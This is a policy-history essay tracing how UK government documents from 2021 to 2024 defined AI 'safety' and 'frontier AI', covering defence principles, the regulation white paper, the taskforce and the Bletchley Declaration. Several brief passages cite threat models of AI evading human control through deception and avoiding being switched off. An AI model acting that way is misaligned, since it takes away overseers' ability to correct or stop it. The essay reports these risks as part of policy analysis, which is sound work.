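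Much in the strategy supports the charge that it treats AI as inevitable, though ministers took for granted only that AI would spread, not what it would do. One of the strategy's three basic assumptions is that AI "will become mainstream in much of the economy", and one chapter is about spreading it to every sector and region. But in that chapter ministers also wanted to know why organisations adopt AI and to gain "an understanding of when not to", and they reported that a third of UK organisations had no plans to use it. They also wrote that choices being made at the time would decide whether AI served peace or war, democracy or authoritarian rule.

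Among the risks of AI, ministers listed bias, loss of privacy, physical and financial harm, disinformation, attacks on critical infrastructure and non-aligned AGI. The claim that they saw AI as solely positive is therefore wrong as stated.

Critch has a better case on self-regulation, given the voluntary standards and the market for assurance. Ministers also gave four reasons for leaving AI to existing regulators, and one of their options for reform was to remove rules that held back innovation. But leaving AI to existing regulators is not self-regulation, because regulators such as the Information Commissioner and the medicines regulator have legal powers. Ministers also admitted that digital businesses sometimes operated "without appropriate guardrails", asked whether the current approach was adequate, and listed new cross-sector rules for AI as another option. They deferred the decision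 to a white paper that was due in early 2022 and came out in March 2023.

Critch could fairly reply that caveats are easy to write and that the list of actions is a better guide. The three chapters end with 29 numbered actions, two of which concern long-term or catastrophic risk. None involves working out when organisations should do without AI, and the nearest is research into what affects its spread. The work assigned to officials favours adoption more than the strategy's more careful passages suggest.

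### "Safe" weapons

The armed forces need a different account of safety because some of their machines are meant to do harm. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published in June 2022 with a wider defence AI strategy, distinguishes "safe" from related terms more clearly than the national strategy does, with separate chapters on using AI safely, legally and ethically. Safety means that AI should not cause "inadvertent harm or danger" in use. Ethics concerns whether its use fits the values of the armed forces and of society, and the law includes the rules of armed conflict.

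Suppose a missile uses AI to steer. If it sinks the warship it was aimed at, it has killed people but has not been unsafe in this sense. It is unsafe if it explodes in its launcher or mistakes a fishing boat for the warship. If an officer deliberately aims it at the fishing boat, the attack is unlawful, but the missile may be working perfectly.

This is close to the safety engineer's meaning, and unlike CDEI's version of "safe", it had a body to enforce it, the Defence Safety Authority. The authority sets rules on health, safety and the environment within defence, and has a branch that investigates accidents. The ministry acknowledged that AI would make the authority's work harder, because some systems behave unpredictably in new surroundings and are difficult to test and certify. The authority still had to examine how to assure such systems.

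The ministry also adopted five ethical principles, after more than 18 months of consultation with CDEI's help:

- *Human-centricity*: assess the effects on everyone concerned, including the targets of military action.
- *Responsibility*: make clear which people answer for a system and how they control it.
- *Understanding*: ensure that those who work with a system know enough about it.
- *Bias and harm mitigation*: look for unintended harm and unfair treatment, and reduce them.
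- *Reliability*: show that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

Safety is not a separate principle, though the last two principles cover much of it. The ministry put ethics and safety under different senior officials. It had convened a panel of outside experts and its own staff to advise on ethics, but CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) confirms that the panel had no formal power to make decisions. The panel also played no part in policy on AI safety or lethal autonomous weapons.

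On weapons, the ministry promised "context-appropriate human involvement" wherever a system identifies, selects and attacks targets. The phrase could cover an officer who approves every shot, one who supervises in real time, or one who only set the weapon's limits hours before. Automatic fire is reasonable in the ministry's example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which may need defences that fire faster than anyone can react. The ministry left the amount of human control to be decided case by case. It ruled out only weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, which it said Britain did not have and did not intend to develop.

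In the paper, officials were also reluctant to rule out ideas early. They argued that engineers should deal with AI's dangers during design, testing and use rather than begin by limiting it, just as engineers do not begin a project by asking whether electricity is safe. Officials added that not using AI might sometimes be unethical, much as ministers had written in 2018 of an "ethical imperative" not to hold back innovation. The analogy with electricity is weakest for the unpredictable systems that the same paper describes, since engineers know far better how electricity will behave.

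The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that had commented on drafts of the defence strategy, wanted a further advisory panel for extreme risks from AI in defence. The Ministry of Defence later turned the 2022 approach into a directive to staff, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which introduced the term "dependable". By 2025 the ministry was reporting on how senior officers had begun to check that their organisations followed the five principles.

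The government soon broadened its narrow meaning of "safe". In 2022, an unsafe system was one that did harm by accident. In the later *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, ministers warned that adversaries might use AI in ways that were "malign, unsafe and unethical", using "unsafe" to cover deliberate harm as well.

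## Safety as a principle for regulators: the white paper of 2023

The 2021 strategy left open whether AI needed rules of its own. Ministers worked out an answer in three Command Papers over 19 months. The first was a policy paper, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), which proposed six principles in July 2022 and asked for comments. The white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), set out five principles in March 2023. Ministers responded to comments on the white paper in February 2024, in a paper with the same title, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024).

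### Six principles become five

| July 2022 | March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Ensure that AI is used safely | Safety, security and robustness |
| Ensure that AI is technically secure and functions as designed | Safety, security and robustness |
| Make sure that AI is appropriately transparent and explainable | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
| Embed considerations of fairness into AI | Fairness |
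| Define legal persons' responsibility for AI governance | Accountability and governance |
| Clarify routes to redress or contestability | Contestability and redress |

In 2022 the first two were separate demands. The demand for safe use concerned AI's effects on people. Every regulator, even one that seldom dealt with safety, was to judge how likely AI was to endanger people in its sector, and to keep its requirements comparable with those for products without AI. The demand for technical security concerned the software, which should resist attack, learn from representative data and reliably do what its makers claimed "under conditions of normal use".

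Ministers gave one reason for merging safety, security and robustness, the "significant overlap between these concepts". The concepts do overlap, since a hospital drug pump that a hacker can reprogram is insecure and therefore dangerous. But a pump can be secure and robust and still be unsafe, if it reliably delivers a dose that its designers got wrong. The merged principle requires AI to work "in a robust, secure and safe way" without explaining "safe", and the measures ministers suggested for it are meant to make systems secure and reliable. A regulator reading quickly could take the principle to require only well-built software.

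The loss was smaller than it looks, because ministers still told all regulators to assess risks to safety. They also asked for systems to work properly throughout their lives, where before they had asked for this only in normal use.

Elsewhere in the white paper, the UK government still kept safety and security apart. Ministers wrote that safety risks include physical damage to people and property and damage to mental health, which is close to what safety engineers mean by the term. They illustrated each kind of risk with an invented case. In the safety case, an AI assistant recommends a dangerous activity and the user tries it. Automated cyber attacks illustrate risks to security, biased loan offers risks to fairness, and deepfake pornography risks to human rights.

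The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), said in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* that the five principles together show what "good, responsible, trustworthy AI" looks like. As in the 2021 strategy, safety was one part of being trustworthy.

### How the principle was meant to work

The government issued the principles without making them law, and left existing regulators to decide what each one meant in their own sectors, write guidance for businesses and enforce it with the powers they already had. Ministers rejected the idea of a single AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion and get in the way of the existing ones.

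Ministers expected to create a legal duty for regulators to "have due regard" to the principles when Parliament had time, but would drop the idea if the voluntary arrangement worked well enough. A regulator under this duty would have to show that it had considered safety, but could then conclude that its sector needed no action. *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), the UK government's guide for regulators, loosened these expectations a little further. It said that parts of the guidance might not apply to regulators with a "technology agnostic" approach, meaning those that apply the same rules whether or not a product contains AI.

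The white paper bases rules on how AI is used, not on the technology itself. Ministers gave the example of critical infrastructure, where software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery carries little risk, so not all AI in power stations should be treated as dangerous. Likewise, a chatbot that handles queries for an online clothes shop needs lighter rules than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. Ministers also wanted regulators to consider what would be lost by not using AI, particularly in medicine and heavy industry.

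For the same reason, the government avoided a detailed legal definition of AI. In 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had contrasted this approach with the EU's draft law, which was based on product safety rules and a relatively fixed definition. British regulators would instead identify AI by two characteristics. It is adaptive, because it learns from data and finds patterns that its programmers did not spell out, and autonomous, because it can act without a person's continuing control.

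### An example from medicine

Software sold to read chest X-rays and decide which ones a doctor should look at first is a medical device, so the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is responsible for it. According to the 2022 policy paper, the MHRA wanted a high degree of assurance that AI devices are "acceptably safe and function as intended".

The software functions as intended if it reads X-rays as accurately as the company claims, but whether it is acceptably safe depends on what happens to patients when it is wrong. If it puts one cancer in 50 at the bottom of the list, those patients lose a few hours in a hospital where doctors reach the bottom by evening, while the same mistake could kill someone in a hospital with a six-week backlog. The software is identical in both hospitals, which is the best argument for regulating how it is used.

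If the MHRA decides the device is unsafe, it can have the device taken off the market under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, and serious breaches can lead to prosecution. If the hospital misused patients' records, as the Royal Free did with Streams, the Information Commissioner would act instead.

None of these powers comes from the white paper. The Act is two years older, and the MHRA had published its own plan for AI devices in 2022. The agency could draw on the principle of "safety, security and robustness" when writing guidance, but Parliament had already given the word "safe" legal force here.

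As a contrasting case, the white paper describes a fictional recruitment company whose software shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against some of them. Ministers imagined the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner and the inspectorate for employment agencies writing joint guidance for such companies. It would cover fairness, transparency and the right to challenge a decision, but not safety. The regulators' powers are also uneven, as ministers had admitted in 2022. The Information Commissioner can fine an organisation for breaking data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine one for breaking equality law.

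### Foundation models and severe risks in the white paper

Regulating AI by its uses is harder when one system has thousands of uses. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a vast amount of data, and other companies can adapt it to many tasks. Large language models, which power chatbots, are the best-known kind.

In the 2023 white paper, ministers wrote that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly spread to every product built on it. They still thought it "premature" to regulate these models. They argued that rules might stifle innovation, especially if developers were held responsible for what other companies did with their models.

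One idea in the white paper was to monitor how much computing power developers used to train models, perhaps with compulsory reports on models above a certain size. In the same month, ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models. Its purpose at this stage was to build up British capability in them.

This left an odd gap in the white paper. The government's main example of a safety risk was an assistant that recommends a dangerous activity. The assistant runs on a large language model, and no single regulator was responsible for that technology. Consumer law might help an injured user afterwards, but ministers were not sure that it protected people using AI-based services well enough.

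The 2023 white paper covered the most severe risks in a box about risk assessment, far from the safety principle. A team inside government would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and biological threats. In July 2022, by contrast, ministers had told regulators not to focus on hypothetical risks and had mentioned long-term ones only in general terms. Regulators would still concentrate on present harms. Monitoring the other risks was central government's job, as in the 2021 strategy.

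The new team could suggest changes to a regulator's remit if it found a serious risk that nobody covered, but it had no powers over companies. In the same box, ministers wrote that a pro-innovation approach means "tolerating a certain degree of risk". Some risk is reasonable for a shopping chatbot, but ministers did not say how much existential risk was tolerable.

### Gaps between regulators

Ministers knew that their approach depended on regulators' remits fitting together, and they gave self-driving cars as an example of a gap. Britain keeps its roads safe largely by licensing drivers, but a car driven by software has no driver to license, and a regulator cannot extend its own remit to fill the gap. In this case the government prepared a bill on automated vehicles. It helped that the danger was physical and easy to imagine, and that one department was clearly responsible.

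Many of the 409 organisations and individuals that responded to the white paper expected more gaps of this kind. Some thought the principles could not be enforced without a legal basis. About a third wanted additional, targeted legislation, and many suggested wider powers, because some regulators' legal remits were too narrow for them to apply the principles. Regulators reported that some emerging risks were not clearly any regulator's responsibility. Most respondents thought that people harmed by AI had no adequate way to seek redress, since the harm can be hard to detect and going to court is expensive. Some asked for an AI ombudsman or a new regulator.

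However, over half of respondents agreed that the principles would cover the main risks "when implemented effectively", which is a significant condition. Half thought the government had struck the right balance between innovation and risk, while some of the rest complained that it put growth before safety. These figures come from the government's summary, which often gives proportions but not who the respondents were or how strongly they felt.

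The UK government replied that it would review regulators' powers and remits for gaps. It offered £10 million to improve their expertise in AI and promised a steering committee to coordinate them. It also wrote to 13 regulators, including Ofcom and the nuclear inspectorate, asking them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. The government's *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach* encouraged all other regulators to consider doing the same. Most respondents had supported the legal duty to have regard to the principles, but ministers wanted to see these plans before deciding whether the duty was necessary.

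This is a decent answer to the complaint that regulators lacked skills or contradicted one another, but it does much less for people harmed by a use of AI that no regulator covers. Guidance, money and committees cannot give a regulator powers that Parliament has withheld, and even the proposed duty would have applied only to regulators within their existing remits. The government was conducting a review but had not yet said which gaps it would close.

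### "Safety" widens in the 2024 response

In 2023 ministers said they wanted the framework to be pro-innovation, proportionate, trustworthy, adaptable, clear and collaborative. In February 2024 Donelan wrote that the white paper had been meant from the start to be "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety". The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* later used "pro-safety" again. The five principles had not changed, so this was mostly a new label for an existing policy.

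According to the glossary of the 2024 response, "safety" often means preventing, or protecting people from, "AI-related harms", while "AI security" means protecting AI systems from interference such as cyber attacks. The government had merged safety with security less than a year earlier because they overlapped. It now distinguished them again, and gave safety a much broader meaning than security.

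Ministers sorted the harms into societal harms, misuse and "autonomy risks", their new name for loss of control. The societal harms include discrimination in recruitment, so a biased hiring tool, which had raised questions of fairness in March 2023, could now count as a safety problem too. This official definition is an example of the horizontal concept creep that Fearnley and Habli describe, although the word "often" in it leaves room for narrower uses.

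Meanwhile the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The new name dropped "ethics", and officials said it better reflected the unit's work of helping organisations adopt AI responsibly.

### Rules for uses or rules for models

The largest substantive change was a separate category for "highly capable general-purpose AI". The UK government defined this as foundation models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and at least match the most advanced models of the day. It distinguished them from highly capable narrow models, which do a few things extremely well, often in one field such as biology, and are more likely to fall under an existing regulator.

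Ministers still preferred to regulate the uses of most AI, but they conceded that this approach might miss significant risks from the new category. They illustrated part of the problem with a second hypothetical hiring tool. An accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies buys software that shortlists job applicants. The supplier built it on a foundation model that a foreign company had trained on biased employment records. A well-qualified candidate, Ms Smith, is turned down and brings a discrimination claim.

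Equality law would usually hold the accountants responsible, and in limited circumstances their supplier. It would be very hard to apply to the company that trained the model. Yet the accountants could hardly have inspected the training data, and if they stop using the tool, the same bias remains in every other product built on the model. Ministers worried about this partly because it might discourage firms from buying AI.

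A developer could fairly object that it cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. In the X-ray example, only the hospital knows how long its backlog is, and the developer could not find this out by testing the model. According to Donelan, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the government's approach. They may have been right, but they also had an obvious interest in keeping few binding duties on the companies that build models.

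Ministers had already set out a sensible way to settle such cases in the white paper, where they wrote that legal responsibility should go to whoever is best able to identify, assess and reduce a risk. Under that test, the hospital is responsible for its backlog and the developer for its training data. Ministers thought it too soon to apply the test to developers in 2023, but began to do so in 2024.

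Some dangers give a stronger reason to regulate models themselves than Ms Smith's case does. If a person asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, there may be no regulator to supervise that use, because the person is not a business in a regulated sector. If a system evades human control, the cause may be how the developer trained it. Regulators who wait to see how people use a model may act too late on these risks.

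Ministers therefore outlined possible binding rules for the small number of companies building the most powerful general-purpose models. Officials would identify these models by the computing power used to train them and by tests of what they could do in risky areas, and would move the thresholds as the technology advanced. Companies might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks in specified ways or change how they governed themselves. Ministers also asked when it might be necessary to pause a model's development.

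The government expected that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country", but only once governments understood the risks better. Before legislating, it would need to conclude that existing protections and legal powers were inadequate and that companies could not be relied on to keep voluntary promises. It would also need a targeted remedy that did not unduly harm innovation or competition. Each condition is sensible, but together they could postpone a law almost indefinitely, particularly since much of the evidence about the risks belonged to companies with no legal duty to share it.

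The government promised an update by the end of 2024. The Conservatives lost office that July to Labour, which had promised binding rules.

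## How "frontier AI" became an official term in 2023

In the spring of 2023 the government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce to help Britain build and use foundation models. By the autumn the taskforce was recruiting researchers to test such models for danger. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and defined "frontier AI", and in October they gave a different definition.

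### The work changed before the name

The UK government set out the taskforce's original purpose on 24 April 2023, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The announcement was mainly about growth. The taskforce would give Britain its own "sovereign" capability in foundation models, spread their use through the economy and bring them into public services. Officials expected the first public service pilots within six months. The government cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth.

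The taskforce would work on the "safety and reliability" of the models so that businesses and the public would trust them and use them more. Ministers had given much the same reason for "safe and ethical" AI in 2017.

The emphasis shifted to safety on 18 June, when the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair of the taskforce. According to *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be "a key focus" in the months before the AI Safety Summit, which Britain was to host later that year. AI companies had also promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models, which would help its researchers develop better tests. The taskforce was renamed nearly three months later, so in this case the new name followed a change in its work.

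On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report and announced its new name. Hogarth described its mission as building a team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". He said the taskforce was renamed because an AI system that gets better at writing software may also make cyber attacks easier, and one that gets better at modelling biology may add to biological threats. He argued that a neutral body had to test for such abilities because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Three of the taskforce's first seven advisers worked in national security, among them the director of GCHQ.

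Twelve days later, in the written statement *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers told Parliament that the name acknowledged the taskforce's "role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". Officially, the taskforce also kept its earlier purposes of strengthening British AI capability and delivering uses of frontier models in the public sector.

In practice, the taskforce seems to have worked mainly on risk. Neither progress report mentions the public service pilots, although the second came out just over six months after the April announcement. Officials elsewhere may have run them. In the second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its new researchers, 11 partner organisations, access to computing power and the demonstrations it was preparing for the summit. The demonstrations would cover misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable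 progress.

Hogarth measured the taskforce's progress by its researchers' combined experience of frontier AI. In June the department employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. The total reached 50 years in September and 150 by the end of October. These figures measure hiring rather than research results, but they show that Hogarth was trying to build an organisation of experienced frontier AI researchers.

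### Where the phrase came from

Before 2023, people who wrote about "frontier AI" mostly meant new research. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, traced the phrase in *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public. The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", but defined the adjective "frontier" as pioneering or innovative. One of its examples, from 1955, is about guided missiles, but the emphasis is still on innovation.

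Nerlich found the first uses of the phrase "frontier AI" in the news database Nexis around 2018, quite a few of them in Chinese sources. In March 2018, for instance, *China Daily* reported that China would train experts to work on "frontier AI-related science issues". In the scholarly database Scopus, only nine results contained "frontier AI", and the earliest was a 2019 article on medicine. A finance article from the same year counted expert systems as frontier technology, although programmers had been building them for decades.

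These early uses were neutral or hopeful. The dates are approximate, because Nerlich had to skim hundreds of irrelevant results and thought the Chinese uses needed more research.

The phrase came to imply danger in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to "pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples of such abilities included helping a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception.

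*Frontier AI regulation* (2023) has 24 authors, some of whom later wrote in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, that they had "introduced the term" frontier AI. Jack Stilgoe, an academic who campaigns for responsible AI, said that OpenAI had coined it. OpenAI published the paper on its website, but only four of the authors list the company as an affiliation. The paper also cites an earlier definition of frontier AI, which Toby Shevlane and colleagues had published in May 2023. Their definition covered models that were close to or beyond the average abilities of the most capable existing models, and that also differed from other models in scale, design or behaviour.

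The source of the government's wording is easier to establish. *Frontier AI Regulation* is a summary of the July paper that three of its co-authors, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In September the government used the same words as the summary to define frontier AI, as models whose capabilities could "severely threaten public safety and global security". Two other co-authors, Divya Siddarth, from a non-profit, and Jade Leung, from OpenAI, went to work with the taskforce. It announced Siddarth's secondment on the day of the renaming and Leung's recruitment in October.

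### From danger to capability

*Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper that officials wrote for the summit, gave a new definition of frontier AI that does not mention danger: "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the best of the day. This is closer to the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had founded in July. Ministers used the same category in their 2024 response to the white paper.

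| Who and when | Which models are "frontier" | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety | Possible danger |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Large models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones | Capability |
| UK government, September 2023 | Highly capable foundation models that could severely threaten public safety and global security | Possible danger |
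| UK government, October 2023 | Highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones | Capability |

Anderljung and colleagues had already described a problem with defining frontier AI by its danger. Such a definition keeps regulation tied to its purpose, but somebody has to judge how dangerous a model might be before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. Some of them therefore preferred a definition based on capability. This also suited a summit, because governments could agree on which models to discuss without first agreeing that those models were dangerous.

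Two hypothetical systems help show what the change meant. The first is a general assistant that matches the best models of its day at writing, programming and answering exam questions, but has no known dangerous abilities. The second is a narrow biological design tool whose only ability is to suggest changes that would make a virus spread more easily.

| System | July definition (danger) | October definition (capability) |
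|---|---|---|
| The assistant, when it is new | Probably frontier AI | Frontier AI |
| The assistant, after convincing tests rule out severe danger | Not frontier AI | Frontier AI |
| The assistant, once much better models exist | Frontier AI only if it could be dangerous | Not frontier AI |
| The virus tool | Not frontier AI | Not frontier AI |

The new assistant probably meets the July definition because of the word "could". Anderljung and colleagues wanted to include models that might turn out to be dangerous, and thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of leading models would be among them. Tests that convincingly showed the assistant was not dangerous would remove it from the category. But the researchers were wary of relying on tests alone, because users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. If test results left notable uncertainty, they suggested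 watching the model for perhaps another year.

The virus tool is the most dangerous of these examples, but it falls outside both definitions. Anderljung and colleagues left out narrow models, even dangerous ones, because the people who build them usually intend or foresee the harm and more specific laws can deal with such models. But if someone could produce the virus tool by adapting a foundation model, that foundation model would count as frontier AI. The UK government also left out "powerful narrow AI", and gave AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as an example.

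Neither definition covers narrow systems, even though these can be dangerous. Researchers took a narrow program for discovering drugs and had it look for poisons instead. It produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules, some of them known chemical weapons and others new.

Another problem with the October definition is that a model may stop counting as "frontier" while it is still dangerous. A forum post on AI vocabulary, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, points out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would presumably lose the label once a much more powerful GPT-5 came out. But a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better one appears, so the July definition would still cover it. The older model may even become more dangerous, since more people can obtain and run models that are slightly out of date.

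Neither definition is precise enough for a law, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged about theirs. One option they considered was to regulate every foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations. Training a model on that scale would have cost about $100 million or more in computing power. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, the American research centre CSET explains that such thresholds are appealing because officials can measure and verify computing power fairly easily, and because the cost of reaching the threshold automatically exempts small developers.

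A fixed threshold based on computing power becomes outdated because developers need less computing power each year to get the same result. The government's discussion paper cites research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved the requirement every year. At that rate, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2023 would take an eighth of that in 2026, or about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A model as capable as those a 2023 threshold was meant to cover could therefore fall below it.

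### What counted as a frontier risk

The discussion paper, which officials said was not a statement of government policy, lists a worse information environment, job disruption and bias as societal harms. Misuse covers weapons science, cyber attacks and deliberate disinformation. Loss of control covers people gradually handing decisions to systems with the wrong goals, and systems actively reducing human control.

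Officials therefore put false information in two categories. They counted the harm as societal when nobody intended it, such as when a chatbot confidently recommends a poison as a medicine, and as misuse when someone did, such as when a foreign state uses the same chatbot to write propaganda.

Bias, one of the main concerns of "ethical" AI in 2018, was now also a risk of frontier AI, because models absorb and can magnify the prejudices in their training data. Officials wrote that they had chosen only a few societal harms to discuss and did not mean to play down the others.

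*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) covers present harms more briefly than the main paper does. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for the annex, which looks ahead to 2030. The annex predicts that today's risks, including misinformation and biased decisions, will continue, possibly on a larger scale. It calls the importance of reducing present risks "very substantial" but refers readers to other publications for details.

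The annex says there was too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could threaten human existence, but that many experts thought this highly unlikely. To pose this threat, a system would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

The annex also contains five scenarios for 2030. None is benign, because they were meant to test policies against difficult futures. In one, AI causes unemployment and poverty, and companies use it to make decisions without proper checks for bias. Many users still consider it "technically safe", meaning little more than that it reliably does what its operators expect. Elsewhere the annex uses the term much more broadly, describing AI safety as a "socio-technical challenge" that engineers cannot solve on their own.

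The 2021 strategy and Donelan's statement on the white paper treated safety as one part of being trustworthy. The annex reversed this relation, so that research on AI safety "includes responsible and trustworthy AI". The UK government still made its older argument about trust in the discussion paper, which deals with weapons and loss of control but describes the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust that would permanently deny people the benefits of AI.

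### Should anyone say "frontier AI"?

Helfrich (2024) argued in *The harms of terminology*, published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, that the term itself does harm and that we should reject "so-called 'frontier AI'".

One complaint is about what the word "frontier" brings to mind. Nerlich connects it with the American myth of the frontier, from the conquest of the "Wild West" to *Star Trek*. The forum post on vocabulary mentions someone who associates it with colonialism, and suggests that other people may think of discovery and innovation. Nerlich compares the term to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, since "frontier AI" can suggest pioneering work or mortal danger. That ambiguity was convenient for a government that wanted both to promote the technology and to warn about it. Such associations are weak evidence of harm, though, because officials can use a word without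 acting on its history.

The complaint about attention is more serious. Stilgoe thought the risks on the summit's agenda "mostly imaginary", and accused ministers of letting the AI industry set that agenda. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield, said there was no evidence of an existential threat. He pointed instead to software already used in policing, courts, job interviews and passport checks, which researchers had shown to be inaccurate and prejudiced against women, disabled people and people of colour. Critics writing in Scientific American called the phrase "existential risk" fearmongering.

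The discussion paper listed bias as a frontier risk, but this does not fully answer Sharkey, because most of the software Sharkey mentioned is narrow. A passport scanner that fails more often on people with darker skin is biased, but it is not frontier AI. The traveller still has to rely on existing regulators, despite the gaps that respondents to the white paper had described.

There is nevertheless a good case for having a separate name for the most advanced general models. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why these are hard to regulate:

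- Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and developers may not notice them before release.
- Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent people from misusing it.
- Models can spread quickly through open release, copying or theft, and nobody can then recall them.

Someone therefore has to examine models before release. Few people can do that work, so it makes sense to start with the models whose abilities are least familiar.

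The term also let officials discuss these models without agreeing on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. In the annex, the UK government warned that concentrating on AGI "may not be productive", because a model can be dangerous regardless of how its abilities compare with a person's. For example, a model that is much worse than people at planning a holiday might still be much better than them at finding flaws in software.

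The essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defends thinking ahead about frontier AI, provided that people consider only futures they can reasonably understand from present knowledge. Cyber attacks met that condition in 2023, and Stilgoe's phrase now fits them poorly, because the risk no longer looks imaginary. In spring 2026 AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. That result doesn't answer Sharkey's doubts about existential risk or help the traveller at the passport scanner. "Frontier AI" is a useful name for a small group of models, but it doesn't cover all the ways AI might hurt people.

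The taskforce had "frontier" in its name for only eight weeks. On 2 November 2023 ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute, as announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ministers dropped "frontier" from the name, but the institute's staff still use the word for the models they test.

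## The Bletchley and Seoul summit texts and the founding of the AI Safety Institute

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed a joint text at the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined it a year later. Because other governments had to agree to the wording, the declaration is a weaker guide to what British ministers meant by "safety" than the papers they issued alone that autumn.

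### How the declaration uses "safe"

The Bletchley Declaration first affirms that AI should be "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Here safety is the main requirement, and the other words describe how to meet it. The declaration later refers to "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI that is safe", which makes safety one quality among several. It defines none of these words. Britain's 2021 strategy had treated safety as part of being trustworthy, and the declaration does not make clear whether that was still so.

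"Safety" has a narrower meaning in a list of ten issues that the governments said needed to be addressed. It is one entry, between regulation and human oversight, and the list also includes human rights, fairness, ethics, bias mitigation, and privacy and data protection. The list therefore treats fairness and privacy as separate from safety. The governments called all of these issues "critically important" and urgent.

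The Bletchley Declaration states, "Particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", which implies that AI also poses safety risks elsewhere. The governments traced the frontier risks to deliberate misuse and problems of control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They used the capability-based definition of frontier AI that British officials had published the week before, but added some narrow systems with harmful abilities. A narrow tool for making viruses spread more easily could therefore count as frontier AI under the declaration, though both of the UK's earlier definitions excluded it.

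The Bletchley Declaration mostly uses "responsible" to describe AI, but one paragraph says that companies building "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. The governments encouraged these companies to be open about their plans but did not require it.

The governments also planned less work on bias than on catastrophe. They resolved to cooperate on the whole range of risks, but set an agenda only for frontier AI. Under that agenda, they would build a shared scientific understanding of its risks, and each country would develop its own policies.

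### Why so many governments could agree

China was among the countries that agreed to the declaration, and the wording helps to explain how it could. The text allows countries to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and it uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times. It includes the British ministers' preferred terms, "pro-innovation and proportionate", but states only that countries "should consider" the importance of such an approach. It also includes a paragraph for developing countries on the digital divide and on building up their own AI capacity.

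The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights and fundamental freedoms but not democracy. Britain's 2021 strategy had referred to "democratic norms", and the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which China did not sign, referred to "democratic values". The omission probably made the Bletchley text easier for China to accept, although the wording alone cannot show what the negotiators wanted.

Vague wording also helped the governments agree. They noted risks from AI that can "manipulate content or generate deceptive content", but didn't have to decide what counts as deceptive. One government could therefore agree to the sentence with a fake video of an opposition leader in mind, while another might have been thinking of a genuine video that it wanted to dismiss as fake.

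A smaller group dealt with the more practical question of who would test AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the second day, lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies, but not China.

### The British agenda and its critics

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide to the summit's scope that officials updated the day before it opened, acknowledged that AI safety had no agreed definition. It defined the term very broadly as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", whether or not anyone intended them. Psychological and economic harm counted as well as physical harm. Three months later, ministers used much the same definition in their response to the white paper.

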